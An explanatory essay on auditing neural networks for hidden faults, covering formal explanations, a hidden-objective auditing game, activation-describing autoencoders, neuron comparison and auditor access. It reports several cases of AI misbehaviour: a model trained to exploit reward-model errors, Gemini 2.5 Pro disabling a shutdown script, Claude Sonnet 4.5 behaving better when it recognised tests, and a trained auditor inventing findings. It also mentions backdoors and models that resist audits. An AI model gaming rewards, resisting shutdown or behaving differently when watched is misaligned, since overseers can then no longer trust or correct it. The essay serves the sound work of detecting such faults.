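A formal explanation, like the conditions that Kolárik and colleagues extracted, gives this kind of guarantee for a single decision. In its simplest form, it is a set of input features whose values guarantee the answer, however the other features vary within agreed limits. Suppose a solver proves that an applicant's low income is enough to make a network reject the loan application. The auditor then knows, without testing every postcode, that no other postcode would have helped this applicant.

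Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026), in *FAME*, give a precise definition. Let x be the original input and Ω(x) the set of variations that the auditor wants to cover. A set S of features is an explanation if

for every x′ in Ω(x): if x′ᵢ = xᵢ for all i in S, the network gives x′ the same answer as x

The set of all features always guarantees the decision, so researchers look for a minimal explanation, a set that loses this guarantee if any feature is removed. One decision can have several minimal explanations. In the paper's example with three inputs, x1 alone determines the answer, and so do x2 and x3 together.

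A single minimal explanation can mislead an auditor. Suppose the network approves only people who have both a high income and a favoured postcode. If it rejects someone with neither, that decision has two minimal explanations, their income and their postcode. An auditor who saw only the one about income would have a correct proof, but could miss that the network rejects everyone without a favoured postcode.

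The simplest way to find a minimal explanation is to free features one at a time, using a solver after each step to check whether the guarantee still holds. For an image, this can take thousands of slow checks, and the result depends on the order in which the pixels are freed. Checking every pixel separately and then freeing all those that pass doesn't work, because two pixels that are harmless to free individually can change the answer when freed together.

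FAME avoids this by calculating, for each pixel j, an upper limit c_j on how much that pixel could help a rival class. If the network's chosen class leads by at least b on the original image, a whole group of pixels can vary at once as long as

(sum of c_j over the group) ≤ b

This has to hold for every rival class, each with its own limits and lead. Suppose the lead over one rival is 5, and three pixels could reduce it by at most 3, 2 and 4. Any one can safely vary alone. The pixels with limits 3 and 2 can vary together, since their total of 5 doesn't exceed the lead, but those with limits 3 and 4 can't, because their total is 7. FAME looks for the largest group whose total stays within the lead for every rival, then recalculates the limits over a smaller set of inputs and tries to let more pixels vary.

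Boumazouza and colleagues report smaller explanations and shorter runtimes than VeriX+, an improved version of VeriX, on medium-sized and large networks. They also produced explanations for a ResNet, a common type of deep image classifier, on the small photographs of CIFAR-10, where exact methods become impractical. FAME's limits are cautious, so its explanations are always valid but may include pixels that don't matter. To estimate how many, the researchers search for real counterexamples. If freeing one more pixel lets them change the network's answer, that pixel has to stay in the explanation. When the limits are too loose, FAME can't free any pixels, and the explanation is the whole image.

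Someone still has to write the property as a formula and choose the set of inputs. The formula is easy to write for "the class stays the same" but not for "the assistant doesn't deceive its user". The set of inputs is usually a small region around one example, and Boumazouza and colleagues cite work in which even specially trained image classifiers had provably safe regions of only a few pixels. They also warn that an explanation calculated on a simpler surrogate may not hold for the original model, as with proofs about trees that approximate a network.

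### The hidden-objective game

An auditor often doesn't know which property to check. TechRadar's *'Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code'* reported in November 2026 that small changes to a model's weights can hide behaviour that is rarely triggered. Ordinary use may therefore never reveal it.

In 2025, Anthropic tested whether auditors could find a problem of this kind without knowing about it beforehand. Its researchers trained a language model to exploit errors in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. The model learned 52 such errors, such as a supposed preference for recipes with chocolate. Its hidden objective was to do whatever a reward model would score highly, whether or not the user wanted it.

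Four teams then investigated the model without knowing any of this. After an open-ended investigation, each team received one of the 52 odd behaviours. The team had to explain what caused that behaviour and list the model's other bad behaviours with the same cause. The graders looked for the general explanation, that the model had learned to exploit systematic errors in reward models, and for a complete list of the errors.

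Three teams had the weights and the training data, and all three found the objective. Their methods included sparse autoencoders, attacks on the model's behaviour and searches of the training data. The fourth team could only prompt the model and did not find the objective.

The losing team lacked the training data as well as white-box access, so we can't tell from the game which of the two it needed, although the result is often taken as a victory for white-box access. Four teams is also a very small sample. Still, sparse autoencoders seem to have been useful. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) criticizes the effort that researchers have put into autoencoders, but lists extracting a hidden goal among the things they are good for.

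### Descriptions of activations in plain English

A later experiment on the same model comes closer to separating the two kinds of access. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained a pair of language models to describe activations. One model, V, receives a list of activations h from the middle or later layers of the model under study and writes a short text. The other, R, sees only the text and tries to rebuild the activations. Training minimises

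average of ‖h − R(V(h))‖²

which is the squared distance between the original and rebuilt activations. The text therefore serves as a reconstruction in words, and R provides a way of checking it. The finished pairs explained 60–80% of the variance in the activations. Always guessing the average would score 0%, and a perfect rebuild 100%.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked AI agents to find out what was wrong with the model from the 2025 game. Agents with these descriptions found the root cause more often than agents with the baseline tools, and they could succeed without the training data, which earlier agents could not do. This is the best evidence here that a model's activations alone can lead an auditor to an objective nobody has mentioned.

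The descriptions also helped with a fault that nobody had planted. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model was fixated on the idea that the user's first language was Russian. This led the researchers to training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the answer. The finding is convincing whether or not the descriptions were accurate, because the researchers could check it in the training data.

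Some of the descriptions are false. For a text about a historical dynasty, a description might name a king whom the text never mentions. The training objective doesn't prevent this, since it scores how well the whole description lets R rebuild the activations, not whether each sentence is true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the general theme is usually right even when the details are wrong, and that a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs across neighbouring tokens. They use the descriptions to generate hypotheses, which they then test in other ways.

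One such test used the rhyme "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", which Opus 4.6 normally continues with a line ending in "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" throughout the description, along with related words, and had R turn the original and edited descriptions into activations. They then steered the model using the difference between those activations. The steering worked about half the time, so the description had captured something the model uses, but not precisely enough to control it reliably.

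### Comparing neurons before and after fine-tuning

The November 2026 work on neurons uses the weights for discovery. In its second part, Shone and Dunlap compared every neuron of a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the base model, and found that fine-tuning reuses the functions that neurons already had. If so, an auditor can look up what the most changed neurons did before fine-tuning as a clue to what the fine-tuning was for.

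Shone and Dunlap tried this on models that other researchers had given known faults, and report that the neurons helped an auditor find the hidden behaviours. Some models had backdoors. Some showed emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow bad task makes a model behave badly in general. Others had picked up a trait through subliminal learning, in which a model is trained on another model's output that never mentions the trait.

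The comparison requires the base model, just as Bulut's experiments required the clean twin. A developer always has the base model, and so does anyone who audits a fine-tuned version of an open model, but an outsider who receives only the finished commercial model does not. The neurons must also be chosen, which a Claude agent or a similarity search did using the texts that activate each neuron most, an automatically generated description of the neuron, and the words it makes more likely.

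Single neurons also detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar text, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. That disadvantage matters less in an open-ended audit, because auditors don't have labelled examples of behaviours they haven't discovered yet.

### What auditors find without looking inside

White-box tools take effort, so they are worth using only if they find things that simpler methods miss. Sometimes they aren't necessary. Nanda and colleagues describe a test in which Gemini 2.5 Pro solved mathematics problems in a computer terminal. The researchers told the model that it would be shut down when it asked for the next problem, even though some remained. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, which looks like self-preservation.

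The researchers began by reading the model's written reasoning. The model seemed confused because it could not both finish its problems and allow the shutdown. When the researchers changed the prompt to say that the shutdown took priority over everything else, the model always complied, and they never needed to examine its activations.

Auditing by conversation is also improving. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 to question other models that had hidden behaviours written into their instructions. They first rewarded the auditor for finding something alarming or for naming the planted behaviour, and it learned to invent findings or state conclusions it had not established. They got better results when a judge compared two investigations of the same model, and when half of the training targeted avoiding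 false alarms.

The trained auditor scored 72.7 for audit quality, compared with 68.0 for the much larger Claude Opus 4.6, and almost never accused a harmless model. It typically ran controlled experiments, varying one scenario in several ways, instead of pressing for a confession. It also did well on models whose hidden behaviour came from fine-tuning. But Rosu and Wang note that the auditing systems developers use largely fail on models trained to resist an audit.

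Behavioural tests can also fail because the model recognises them. When Anthropic ran its usual alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misbehaviour fell to 0%. According to Nanda and colleagues, the model had become better at noticing tests and at choosing the most ethical action when it noticed one. Lindsey's team found a direction in the activations that represented this awareness, and when they subtracted it, the rate rose to about 8%. The edited model isn't quite the one people will use, and the edit itself may have caused some of the misbehaviour, but the 0% is still no longer reassuring.

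Lindsey expects black-box methods to become less reliable as models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If the trend continues, the approach that worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro will work less often.

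### Deploying the readable version

If the developer deploys the reconstruction, an auditor no longer has to check whether findings about it also hold for the original network. Even an unfaithful reconstruction can then be useful. For example, one decision tree landed a simulated spacecraft better than the network it was meant to reconstruct.

AI safety researchers have discussed doing this with large models. They would train a network they don't trust, describe what each part does, and correct anything unwanted in the description, such as a part that reasons about the network's human supervisors. They would then build a new model from the corrected description. For each part, people would carry out the described function on many examples, and a small network would learn to imitate them. In an image classifier, one small network might learn to find wheels and another to find windows, and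 a third would use their outputs to decide where a car is likely to be.

Building a replacement for a network can reveal misunderstandings that an audit might miss. If researchers misunderstand part of the network, the replacement will lack something the original had and should perform worse, which ordinary tests can detect. In an audit, the same misunderstanding may let a dangerous model pass.

This seems right for most mistakes, but not all. Suppose a driving network has a part that makes it brake for an obstacle so rare that it never appears in the tests. If the researchers overlook that part, their replacement will score just as well as the original but be more dangerous. An error only reduces performance if the missing part affects something that people measure.

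A more basic objection is that building a replacement takes more understanding than auditing does. An auditor may have to find only one bad mechanism, while a builder has to understand nearly everything that makes the model capable well enough to rebuild it. No one understands a language model that well. If people can't understand some of the model's functions, they can't demonstrate them for a small network to copy.

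The size of the parts causes another difficulty. With very small parts, such as one that checks whether two inputs are both 1, the replacement would work well, but nobody could tell from the parts whether the whole model seeks power. With large parts, people could see what the model does overall, but might not be able to perform each part's function themselves.

The replacement would also take a lot of computation, because every part would need a separate network. The researchers could train one ordinary network to imitate the whole assembly, but that network would be unreadable, and tests would be the only evidence that it matched the readable version. They could at least run the slow, readable version on any input that worried them. They could also replace only some parts and leave those that seem harmless or that nobody can decipher.

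None of this is necessary for a controller with few inputs, because an exactly equivalent tree can replace the network without reducing performance.

### What access auditors need and get

All of these methods depend on what the developer lets an auditor do. Casper and colleagues list the techniques that each level of access makes possible:

| The auditor has | Techniques this adds |
|---|---|
| Queries and outputs | Test sets, manual attacks, automated attacks that need no gradients |
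| Output probabilities | Attacks guided by those probabilities |
| Use of weights, activations and gradients | Gradient-based attacks, study of internal mechanisms, fine-tuning to look for dormant abilities |
| Documents, code and training data | Tracing faults to the data or to design decisions |

Auditors can use every technique in the third row without copying the weights, so a developer who fears theft has reason to control how auditors work, but not to limit them to queries. Casper and colleagues suggest controlling this work through restricted software interfaces, secure rooms and legal agreements of the kind other industries use.

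They also warn that a developer who knows the black-box tests can change how the model answers them without fixing the underlying fault. Because an audit's value depends so much on access, they want every audit report to state what access the auditors had. But when Google lobbied on the European Union's AI Act in 2021, it claimed that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than direct access to its source code, such as auditing its inputs and outputs. Google has a point about source code, which contains little about what a network learned, but the point doesn't extend to the weights, where that learning is stored.

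The hidden-objective game suggests that the last row of the table deserves as much attention as the third. Training data is also easier to read than weights, and the data finally explained why Claude answered in Russian.

In 2024, outside auditors of leading proprietary models had little more than black-box access. Deeper access still seems to have been debated in October 2026, when Mowshowitz (2026) wrote of a "quest for embedded evaluators" in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Much of the public white-box work uses open models, such as Llama and Qwen, which anyone can inspect. Anthropic itself conducted the white-box audits of Claude described above.

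An investigator who has the device that a model runs on can also use forensic software to copy the model's weights out of the device's memory and load them on a laboratory computer, where white-box tools work as usual. This is most useful for models that keep learning after deployment, since their weights no longer match the developer's file. It also lets the investigator check that the model in use is the one that passed the audit. The method can't help with a chatbot that runs in a company's data centre, unless the company or a court gives the investigator access to the machines.

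### Full understanding or useful tools?

In December 2025, Nanda and colleagues announced that the interpretability team at Google DeepMind had stopped trying to reverse engineer networks completely. They wrote that even near-complete reverse engineering seemed far from achievable, while partial understanding had already been useful, as with Sonnet 4.5. They now choose a concrete task that represents a real safety problem, try the simplest methods first, and judge a method by whether it helps with the task.

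The team's experience with sparse autoencoders was a large part of the reason. They spent much of 2024 improving how accurately autoencoders reconstruct activations, but could not say how useful a smaller error was. They learned more from practical tests. They had predicted that a classifier built from a few readable features would perform better on unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false. Autoencoders were no better at suppressing Sonnet 4.5's awareness of tests than the simpler method of subtracting a direction.

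A commenter on the post objected that important discoveries usually come from open-ended curiosity, and that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their work would be useful. Another replied that the great majority of progress comes from modest steps. Nanda and colleagues accept that basic science may produce the biggest breakthroughs and want some of the field to keep doing it. But they think more researchers already follow their curiosity than the results justify, so the next researcher should probably do something practical.

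*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues more sharply that interpretability research has overhead that black-box methods don't, so if both compete on the same measure, the work that survives will be whatever scores well rather than whatever produces understanding. It says the plain-English descriptions of activations fail on both counts, because nobody can trace which part of an activation led to a given claim, and the claim may be invented. This criticism understates how useful the descriptions were, since they led researchers to the faulty training data, but it is fair about what they leave unexplained.

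The disagreement partly depends on what people want from an audit. The pragmatic approach is well suited to finding a hidden problem, which doesn't require understanding the whole model. Showing that no such problem exists is much harder with partial understanding, because the problem could be in the part nobody has understood. Replacing a model with a readable one requires a nearly complete account of it. If researchers gave up on full understanding, they would lose most of their hope of showing that a large model has no hidden problems, or of replacing it with a readable one. Nanda and colleagues would answer that full understanding is too far off to help with the first dangerous systems, which they think could arrive fairly soon and resemble current language models.

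The case for continuing became stronger in November 2026. Cammarata claims that most neurons are readable even in models with up to trillions of weights, and wants AI agents to run experiments on networks at a scale people could not manage. The agents that described neurons for Tigges and colleagues were a first step. If this works, cheap AI labour could make a complete account more achievable than it seemed a year earlier, although neuron labels alone would not be enough. Lindsey announced on 3 December, about three weeks after Goodfire's measurements came out, that Anthropic's team had also turned towards near-term safety work.
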